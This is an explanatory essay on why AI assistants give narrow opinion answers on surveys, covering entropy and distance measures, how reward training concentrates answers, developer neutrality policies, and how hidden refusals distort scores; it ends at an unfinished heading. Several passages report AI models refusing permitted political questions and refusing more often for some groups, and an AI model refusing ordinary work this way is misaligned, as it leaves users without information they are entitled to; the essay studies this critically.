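# Neutrality by design or loss of minority views: how to interpret the narrow opinions of AI assistants

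## How an assistant's range of opinions is measured and why training narrows it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a statistical model that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next in a text. People ask assistants about politics, morals and religion, and since the early 2020s researchers have given them opinion surveys to compare their answers with the public's. An assistant's answers usually vary much less than people's do, and less than those of the same model at an earlier stage of training.

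An assistant's narrow range of opinions could have two explanations. The developer may have intended it. A company that does not want its assistant to take sides on contested questions may train it to decline or to set out both sides every time, and either habit makes its answers very uniform. Or training may have suppressed views that people hold, so that the assistant no longer volunteers them, or can no longer state them properly when asked. Both can produce the same low score on a survey. Telling them apart takes several kinds of test, which all use a few terms and a little arithmetic.

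### From base model to answer distribution

Developers build an assistant in two stages. First, they train a base model solely to continue text, using an enormous amount of writing. Given a question about banning cars, this model may continue in the voice of an angry shopkeeper or a transport planner, or it may add three more questions, because people also write lists of questions. In the second stage, called post-training, developers show the model example answers and adjust it further with ratings or other rewards until it reliably behaves as an assistant.

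At either stage a model has an answer distribution for any given question: the share of its answers, or of its probability, that goes to each possible answer. A population has one too. Take a hypothetical survey question, whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, with the options "yes", "yes, with exemptions" and "no". Suppose that 50% of people answer yes, 30% yes with exemptions and 20% no, and that a hypothetical assistant puts 97% on yes, 2% on exemptions and 1% on no. (The example owes a good deal to Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, who use a question about car-free streets with the same invented human shares.)

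Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out a procedure for measuring a model's opinions that many later studies use or criticise. They take a question from an existing opinion poll, letter the options A, B, C and so on, and record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token, ignoring all other tokens. They set the survey's "Refused" option aside for a separate comparison and rescale the remaining letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. If those letters hold 80% of the probability between them, for example, each letter's probability is divided by 0.8. Running the model once on the question gives the whole distribution. Where a company does not release probabilities, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

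This is a forced-choice question, so an assistant has to pick a letter even if it would give a long, careful answer in conversation. The format has other defects, such as sensitivity to the order of the options.

### Two measures of narrowness

Entropy measures how spread out an answer distribution is. With p standing for the share of each option, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For the hypothetical public, this comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. An answer that never varies has an entropy of zero. The maximum depends on the number of options, and for three it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers often divide the entropy by its maximum. The result, called the normalised entropy, runs from 0 to 1.

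The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The differences between the hypothetical public and the hypothetical assistant are 0.47, 0.28 and 0.19, which add up to 0.94, so the distance is 0.47. This means that 47% of the assistant's answers would have to move to a different option for its shares to match the public's.

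| Hypothetical car question | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0 |
| The assistant | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| A model with the public's shares reversed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

The last row shows that a model's answers can have the same entropy as the public's and still misrepresent public opinion, because entropy ignores which answers are popular. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If everybody answered "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would get the same score as one that always chose "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore preferred the Wasserstein distance, which grows with how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match.

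### What the surveys found

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on it, some base models and some post-trained on human feedback. Each group's answers were closer to those of the population as a whole than any model's were, and the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were further away than those of its base models.

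The most striking case was text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, which typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The researchers reduced each political group's answers to the most common response to each question and compared the model's answers with these. On contentious topics, the model's answers converged on the most common responses among liberals and moderates, without reflecting the disagreement within those groups.

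At least in this format, text-davinci-003's narrow range of answers did not come from staying neutral by declining to answer. Developers encourage models post-trained on human feedback to avoid taking a stance on contentious issues, but when given a list of options, some of these models chose to refuse as little as 1–2% of the time, about as rarely as people did.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. They gave one post-trained model from Anthropic the 2,556 questions in their GlobalOpinionQA dataset, which come from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong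 economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

On another question in the same study, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model put 67.3% on "Depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "Morally unacceptable", the answer that about 31% of both Americans and Russians give. When allowed to write freely, it added that as an AI system it does not make moral judgments. So in this one study, one model strongly favored one side on the first question and mostly avoided taking a side on the second, and on both it left out a view that a large minority holds. When told to answer the second question as someone from Russia would, it put 73.9% on "Morally unacceptable", more than twice the real Russian share.

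The main results in GlobalOpinionQA cover only that one post-trained model, so they cannot show that post-training caused the narrowing. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of reward training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the same questions to models before and after post-training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, on which 0 also means identical. The distance from the US public rose from 0.36 to 0.52 between the base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 7B, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA 2 13B. For a GPT-3 pair it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, though they could not confirm that one model was the post-trained version of the other.

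Those models are old, but the gap persists in newer ones. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three matched pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew questions about the economy, for the US public as a whole and for six groups within it. Each model answered as though it were a survey participant, using free text rather than option letters, and a second model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In a separate task, each model directly estimated the share of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real shares.

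| Model pair | Answering as participants: base | Answering as participants: post-trained | Stating the shares: base | Stating the shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were not good at this. Spreading the answers evenly over the options, which takes no knowledge of anyone's opinions, scores 0.271. Post-training made the models' own answers much worse but mostly improved their estimates of other people's answers, and the best estimates (0.142) came from a post-trained assistant, Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence against the simplest account of loss, in which post-training erases the information that a fifth of people disagree. It does not show that a model could still make those people's case, since quoting a percentage is easier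 than arguing a position. The leading companies do not release the base versions of their largest models, so no one outside those companies knows whether the same gap holds for them.

The hypothetical assistant's entropy, 14% of the maximum, seems realistic given other recent figures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test with 20 OpinionQA questions and five personas for each, in which the model answered every combination 50 times. All 50 answers were the same in 57 of the 100 combinations, and the mean entropy was 9% of the maximum. The use of personas makes this result somewhat less surprising, since a real person asked the same question 50 times would also tend to repeat her answer.

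When nearly everyone agrees on a question, a narrow distribution of answers is accurate, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found that post-trained models did better than their base versions on questions where people mostly agree, but worse where people are divided. The advantage disappeared at a normalised human entropy of around 0.8. The hypothetical car question has an entropy of 0.94, which is in the range where post-trained models did worse.

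### Why optimisation concentrates answers

The best-understood cause is how developers use ratings. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. Under the usual formula, a larger gap between two answers' scores means that more raters prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.5 means that about 62% do. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

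That last step, taken literally, leaves no room for minority views. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first gets a very slightly higher score, and a model that maximises its score will give that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme result "preference collapse" and stress that it can happen even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already shown that plain reward maximisation collapses the model's output distribution.

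Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In the notation of Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, training looks for the distribution that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

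where a larger β means a weaker penalty and so more pressure from the reward. The solution is known exactly. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(β × reward), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For any two answers A and B, it follows that

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets.

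The exponential causes the narrowing. In a hypothetical version of the car question with only two views, the starting model favours the ban in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%, and raters' choices give the favourable answers a reward 0.5 higher. The old odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 5 the multiplier is exp(2.5), about 12, so the new odds are about 18 to 1 and the opposing view keeps roughly 5% of the answers. At β = 10 the multiplier is exp(5), about 148, and the opposing view drops below 0.5%. This happens without any mistake by the raters, even though the reward model correctly reflects that about 38% of them preferred the opposing answer and the optimiser works as intended.

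Real settings can be far more extreme. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) analyse a commonly used setting equivalent to β = 1,000 (their coefficient is the reciprocal, 0.001). At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. These figures describe the end point of training, and developers can stop well short of it. Stopping early preserves some variety but, as Xiao and colleagues note, leaves the target as lopsided as before.

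By the same formula, narrowing does not happen between two views that earn equal rewards, because their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model. Concentration follows from the objective that developers usually pick, but they can choose others. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that every answer above a quality threshold ends up equally likely, while Xiao and colleagues change the penalty so that the model's shares match the raters' preferences.

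Training on example answers narrows a model's range of answers, as reward training does. Dierking and colleagues observe that if each prompt comes with one target answer, a model that fits the examples perfectly will always give that answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", repeating each request eight times where possible. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. In three post-training pipelines with public intermediate versions, training on examples moved the models further toward the answers that models share than any other stage did, and the later stages changed little.

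No company has a policy on trees, yet a model can still tend to favor oak, so a good deal of narrowing evidently happens without anyone intending it. There is no obvious reason opinions would be an exception. Still, a tendency to favor oak is weak evidence about a model's answers on abortion or immigration, where developers do have policies and may well have trained for them.

The same arithmetic applies if raters are instructed to prefer replies that set out several positions without endorsing any. If these balanced replies take the place of those favouring the ban in the hypothetical sum above, their share rises from 60% to about 95% at β = 5 and past 99.5% at β = 10. With the same reward gap of 0.5, even a kind of reply that makes up one in twenty of the starting model's answers becomes the majority once β passes about 5.9. If a tester sorts replies by the position they take, entropy falls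 toward zero just as it does when a minority view disappears. Low entropy alone therefore cannot show whether training has produced the neutrality the developer asked for or removed a minority view.

### Three aims for an assistant

Whether narrow answers are a failure also depends on what an assistant ought to do with disagreement in the first place. Sorensen and colleagues separate three aims:

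- Overton pluralism: the assistant's response covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the assistant faithfully takes up a particular viewpoint when someone specifies it.
- Distributional pluralism: the assistant gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

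Each aim needs its own test, and Wu and Bodhwani argue that none of the tests can replace another. To check the first aim on the hypothetical car question, a tester would look for all three positions in a free-form reply. For the second, the tester might tell the assistant to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, then check whether the reply follows from that priority. For the third, the tester would need the 50/30/20 split and a distance measure.

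An assistant can pass one of these tests and fail another. The hypothetical assistant with 97% for yes fails badly on matching shares, yet it might argue the case against the ban very well on request, which is why Dierking and colleagues treat a narrow default and poor steerability as separate properties. The aims can also conflict. An assistant that told 50% of its users yes, 30% yes with exemptions and 20% no would match the public perfectly, but each user would hear only one view. An assistant that gave every user all three positions would cover the range, but its answers would not vary.

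Each of the three approaches also has risks. Covering the range requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn range leads to false balance. Steering toward a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. Matching the share of people who hold each opinion means repeating harmful opinions just as often. It also requires choosing a population to match, and a general-purpose assistant with users all over the world has no obvious one.

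When researchers run OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA on an assistant's default answers, they test only whether the share of answers expressing each opinion matches the share of the public that holds it. A developer that has chosen neutrality was not aiming for that match, so a distance of 0.47 from the public need not concern it. A user who opposes the car ban has more reason to care whether the assistant mentions that view in conversation, and whether it can argue for it when asked.

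## What deliberate neutrality would look like, and what a loss of views would look like

A tester needs to know what an assistant's developer wanted before judging whether the assistant's narrow answers are deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both have published tests of their models' political bias. Neither company wants its assistant to stay silent about politics. If an assistant from either company refuses most contested questions, it is departing from the stated policy, even if its silence looks neutral.

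### What developers ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override the root rules, and only OpenAI can change the system rules, which may vary with the product or the user's age. Below these come instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines. A user must explicitly ask to switch off a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, the guideline against swearing lapses if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

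The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two rules on opinions at the user level of the February 2025 version, near the bottom of the hierarchy. They tell the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. So an OpenAI assistant that normally sets out all sides of the car ban should give only the case against it when a user asks for that. The same list prohibits targeted political manipulation, extremist agendas that promote violence, and hateful content about protected groups. A request that conflicts with one of these rules can fail even though the model is able to express the view. Businesses can also change the defaults, but they may not have the model present itself as neutral while it promotes an agenda, according to McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

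OpenAI issued the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document has been reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found that the ranking of authority was fundamentally unchanged and that user-level rules could still be explicitly overridden. However, the update adjusted some defaults, and OpenAI had already revised the document in August, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records. A tester should use the version that was current when OpenAI trained the model, which may not be the latest one.

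A test in ChatGPT may give different results from a test of the same model in another company's product, because OpenAI can add system messages that outside businesses cannot see. OpenAI also promises that customisation, personalisation and localisation in ChatGPT will not override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. The objectivity rule is above that level, so ChatGPT would breach OpenAI's policy if its default answer on the car ban changed with what it had stored about a user's politics.

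The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgment than on ranked rules, but it leads to similar behaviour on politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic also wants it to be able to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults.

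A published policy is evidence only of what the developer intended. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, and even the most compliant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's document and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. So if an assistant behaves in a way its developer never asked for, the cause could be poor execution, a loss of views, or both.

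### How developers test themselves

The political-bias evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025 is useful because it shows what the company counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

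- User invalidation: the reply dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: the reply mirrors and amplifies the political slant of the question.
- Personal political expression: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage: the reply emphasises one perspective or leaves out others where several are legitimate and the user has not asked for one side only.
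- Political refusals: the model declines a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

On this definition, unjustified refusals and the omission of legitimate views are both forms of bias. An OpenAI assistant that gives everyone the same three-sided answer is following the company's policy, but one that never mentions the 20% who oppose the hypothetical car ban is not.

The worst average scores were 0.138 for the model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically,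 one reply in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair requested the same piece of work from opposing political sides, such as an argument for each US party's approach to healthcare, and a grading model compared the depth and quality of the two replies. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides alike in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, with refusal rates of 5% and 3% respectively. This tests equal treatment more directly than any survey question can. However, a model that argued both sides equally badly could still pass, and because the pairs follow the division between the two US parties, they can easily miss a third position such as "yes, with exemptions".

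In both cases the company chose the questions, wrote the standard and used its own model as the grader. The results are good evidence of what each company is aiming for but weaker evidence that it has succeeded.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars "woke" AI from US federal contracts. The order requires "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Its neutrality clause prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to apply the order mainly by obtaining documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and model cards. Because the clause covers only intentional encoding, it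 does not apply to views lost unintentionally in training.

### Eight approximations of neutrality

Developers' policies combine several habits that can conflict with each other. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) separates these habits. It argues that full neutrality cannot be achieved and describes eight ways to approximate it: four in a single answer, three in a system's overall behaviour and one in the whole market of AI systems. It rates each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning users' control over what information they get. The table applies this scheme to the hypothetical car question.

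| Level | Approximation | What it would mean for the car question | Where Fisher and colleagues mark it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss the ban | Usefulness, user agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It describes the city's traffic and never gets to the ban | Clarity, user agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all three positions | Safety, clarity |
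| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives drivers and cyclists the same answer | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It adopts each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Rival assistants lean different ways and users choose | Safety, clarity |

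Refusal is easy to recognise, but it can leave people without information they need. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group that cannot find out what its rights are. Refusals can also favour one side overall even when each looks neutral on its own, as when an assistant writes speeches for the ban but declines to write any against it. A tester can only catch this by comparing its responses to requests from both sides.

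Reasonable pluralism, which is close to Sorensen and colleagues' Overton pluralism, gives the user the most information but tends to produce long answers. It also depends on which views count as "reasonable". Fisher and colleagues take the term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague, but a developer soon has to make it more specific because the people who write example answers and rate replies have to include some views and exclude others.

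Some of the eight approximations are incompatible. An assistant with reflective neutrality agrees with each user, which is close to what OpenAI penalises as user escalation. Neutrality through diversity needs assistants that differ, but most current models lean liberal, according to Fisher and colleagues. Parikh found that 105 models tended to name the same tree, which also suggests that many products need not provide much variety. A policy of being "neutral" is therefore too vague to test unless the tester knows which approximation the developer chose.

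### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. An institution is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one view over another. It is neutral in effect if its actions leave no view better or worse off. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted neutrality of aim as a standard for the state but rejected neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any lasting set of institutions influences which ways of life attract followers.

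An assistant can easily be neutral in intent but not in effect, or the reverse. A balanced reply about the car ban, written without intending to favour either side, might still persuade people to support the ban if the arguments for it fit better into a short paragraph. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully verify either kind of neutrality, since intentions are hidden and consequences uncertain. That seems too pessimistic for AI, because developers publish much of what they intend and researchers can measure effects by running experiments on users. A survey score such as the hypothetical assistant's entropy of 0.22 bits measures neither intent nor effect.

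Training an assistant never to change what people believe would also be a mistake. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that such an assistant would lie to stop people from changing their minds. He proposes instead to judge an answer by whether the same percentage of people on each side, and as high a percentage as possible, think it fairly includes their perspective.

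Fisher and colleagues give two further reasons why neutrality is impossible. One is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are positions too. In the car question, an assistant that always recommended the apparent compromise, "Yes, with exemptions", would be taking a side, because that is one of the three answers in dispute. Only 30% of the hypothetical public choose it.

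The other reason is that a neutral party helps whichever side is already stronger. In an international conflict, for example, neutrality often benefits the stronger nation. How well this argument applies to an assistant depends on the form its neutrality takes. Suppose the hypothetical city council is about to ban cars, and a disabled resident asks an assistant to help write an objection. The argument is right if the assistant refuses to help anyone with political writing, because the council has its own lawyers and press officers and loses almost nothing, while the resident may have no other help.

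The argument that neutrality helps the stronger side is much weaker against balanced answers. A reply that gives each of the three positions equal space gives a third of its length to a view that 20% of people hold and another third to a view that 50% hold, which favours the smaller group relative to its numbers. Supporters of the ban might well complain of false balance. Whether a balanced answer favours the stronger or the weaker side depends on the baseline, which could be each view's share of public support, the weight of the evidence or the attention each side gets elsewhere.

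Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, some assistants can be closer to it than others. Fisher and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An assistant that sets out all three positions but argues one of them weakly is more neutral than one that says yes 97% of the time. An assistant that refuses every such question is harder to rank. Fisher and colleagues rate it well on fairness and badly on usefulness, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. Neutrality can still be a goal if it is a matter of degree, but anyone who ranks assistants by it has to specify which kind of neutrality they mean.

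### When uniform answers are wanted

Uniform answers are a fault only for some tasks. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by whether variation helps or harms. Factual questions should get the same answer every time, and safety rules should hold however a user phrases the request. Brainstorming and fiction need variety. When the task is to represent people, uniform answers hide minority groups and cultures.

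A single conversation can include both factual questions and questions that depend partly on values. Evidence should settle whether pollution fell in cities that banned cars, and an assistant that varied its answer to match public opinion would be wrong some of the time. Whether a city should ban cars also depends on how much someone values clean air, trade or easy access. Low entropy is a good sign on the factual question, so a tester who averages entropy across both kinds of question will misjudge the assistant.

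Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, offers a way to tell deliberate neutrality from a loss of views. A question is underdetermined if the facts and premises given are compatible with more than one answer. If a user asks whether a scholarship should go to the student with better grades or the one in greater need, a model can choose only by adding a criterion that the user never supplied. Venugopal conjectures that a model facing such a question cannot always be correct, unbiased and decisive at once. The proof needs only the conflict between correctness and decisiveness, because under his strict definitions a correct answer must follow from the premises, and no decisive answer to an underdetermined question does.

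His practical conclusions are more convincing than his theorem-like framing. Refusing or hedging is sometimes justified because the user has asked for a verdict that the facts do not support. But a balanced answer can also be wrong, since "both options are equally good" is a claim that needs support like any other. When the facts do not settle a question, a better reply names the criterion behind each answer. On the car ban, the assistant might say that someone who cares most about air quality has good reason to support a full ban, while someone who cares most about disabled residents' access has good reason to want exemptions. The assistant could give every user this same reply and still leave the choice open.

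### What each explanation predicts

If the developer chose neutrality and training worked as planned, the narrowing should appear where the policy applies and disappear when a user overrides it. If training removed views, there is no reason to expect the loss to follow the policy's boundaries. In a third case, the developer carries out its policy as intended, but the policy itself leads the assistant to leave out some views. The table shows what a tester should expect in each case.

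| What the tester checks | Deliberate neutrality | Loss of views | A policy that erases views as a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where answers are narrow | On contested topics | On all open questions, including matters of taste | On contested topics and on nearby ones that the policy was not meant to cover |
| Treatment of opposing sides | The same for mirrored requests | One side gets fuller or better answers | Equal for the main sides, while smaller positions go missing |
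| A request to argue a particular view | The assistant argues it well, outside published prohibitions | It dilutes the view or produces a caricature | It succeeds for most views and fails for those that a rule catches |
| Recognition of a view | Intact | The assistant misidentifies the view or garbles its reasons | Usually intact |
| Hypothetical car question, in conversation | All three positions appear | Only "yes" appears, and a request for the case against the ban fails | "For" and "against" appear, and exemptions do not |

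No single row is conclusive. Some narrowing happens on every kind of question, as the oak trees showed, so finding it outside politics does not rule out a deliberate policy on politics. Evidence of design would be much more narrowing on contested topics than on other questions. Equal treatment can mean that the assistant serves both sides equally badly. If the assistant neglects one side but can still argue for it when asked, it has left that view out of its answers but has not lost it.

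Asking a model to state a particular view is more informative, as long as the tester distinguishes refusal from inability. A model may refuse only because the request came close to a rule on hateful or manipulative content. If it complies but people who hold the view would not recognise the result as their own position, that is much better evidence of loss. Even then, the model may never have learned the view. The view was lost only if the base model could state it, and outsiders cannot check this for the largest commercial models.

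The last column is easy to overlook because the developer can truthfully say that everything is working as intended. For example, a company might train its assistant to give "both sides" of every dispute. On the car question, the assistant would then present a case for the ban and a case against it, but leave out the view of the 30% who want exemptions. The policy is meant to be neutral, and mirrored requests would not reveal the omission.

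There is some evidence of such side effects. Dhingra cites research in which alignment techniques that improved safety also reduced demographic and cultural diversity, and other work in which reward models penalised African American English. A developer that wants inoffensive answers can train out a dialect without having anything against it or its speakers. Policies also affect questions they were not written for. When Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the model dates from 2024 and the replies were sorted by GPT-4o, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of a small sample. Still, a loss of views does not easily explain why a model would give several viewpoints even on basic rights, and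 a policy of balance on contested questions would not require it to.

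## Measuring the narrowing without being misled by the test

Before asking why an assistant's answers are narrow, we need to check that they are, because a survey score can mislead. The hypothetical assistant that scored 97% for banning cars might support the ban nearly every time, or it might decline to choose most of the time, or tend to pick whichever option is labeled A.

### Refusals that vanish from the score

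The standard method uses only the probabilities of the option letters. Suppose the hypothetical assistant puts 0.194 on the letter for yes, 0.004 on the letter for yes with exemptions and 0.002 on the letter for no. The other 0.80 goes to words that begin a reply declining to choose, such as "As an AI". The three letters total 0.20, and dividing each probability by that total gives the familiar 97%, 2% and 1%. These percentages don't show that the assistant would have declined to choose in four replies out of five.

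| Hypothetical car question | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Declines | Entropy (bits) | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals discarded | 97% | 2% | 1% | – | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Refusals counted | 19.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 |

(The last column assumes that everyone in the public answers.)

Counting refusals raises the entropy, but the assistant is not expressing any more opinions. About 0.72 of the 0.77 bits come from whether it answers at all, and only 0.04 from what it says when it does. If it declined every time, the entropy would drop to zero. A tester therefore needs to know both how often the assistant declines and how its answers divide when it doesn't. Here the refusal rate fits a policy of not taking sides, but the answers don't, because the assistant still says yes in 97% of the cases where it picks an option.

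In OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues counted only the survey's own "Refused" option as a refusal. Its share was 2.0% for text-davinci-003, 1.5% for the human respondents and between 13% and 21% for the base models. A refusal in the model's own words begins with a different token, so they did not count it. But they found that the answer options together typically held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more for the post-trained models. Hidden refusals on the scale of the hypothetical 80% are therefore unlikely to explain text-davinci-003's narrow answers.

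They matter much more for some other models. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 of the OpinionQA questions to six post-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models and compared their written replies with their first-token probabilities. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the time, and the option with the highest first-token probability differed from its written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. For the largest Llama 2 model, the mismatch was 13.3% and refusals were below 10%. The two studies tested different models, so they can both be right, but a low refusal rate in one model is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

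Refusal rates still differ widely between models. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international political conflicts, GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of the time and Mistral-Small-3.2 never did. Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6% of the time and partly refused another 7.7%. Whether a model answers also depends on the prompt. In one experiment in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no motive for their opinion, while Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt gave it a partisan motive.

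Discarding refusals can also hide unequal treatment. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump, so an analysis of its usable answers would cover only one of the candidates. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of including refusals. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and in one set of prompts it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. None of seven bias measures identified this gap. The measures that could distinguish good replies from bad mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the group refused more often look better treated.

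The same study shows how easily refusals can be miscounted. In a second set of prompts, the model refused 1.76 times as often for North Koreans, but the researchers' first search put the ratio at 1.15 because it missed 20 refusals in which "can't" had a curly apostrophe. The study tested only one small model, so it can't show how large such gaps usually are. Still, Kashif and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers report refusals as a separate outcome in any test, broken down by group, with a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer.

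### The order of the options

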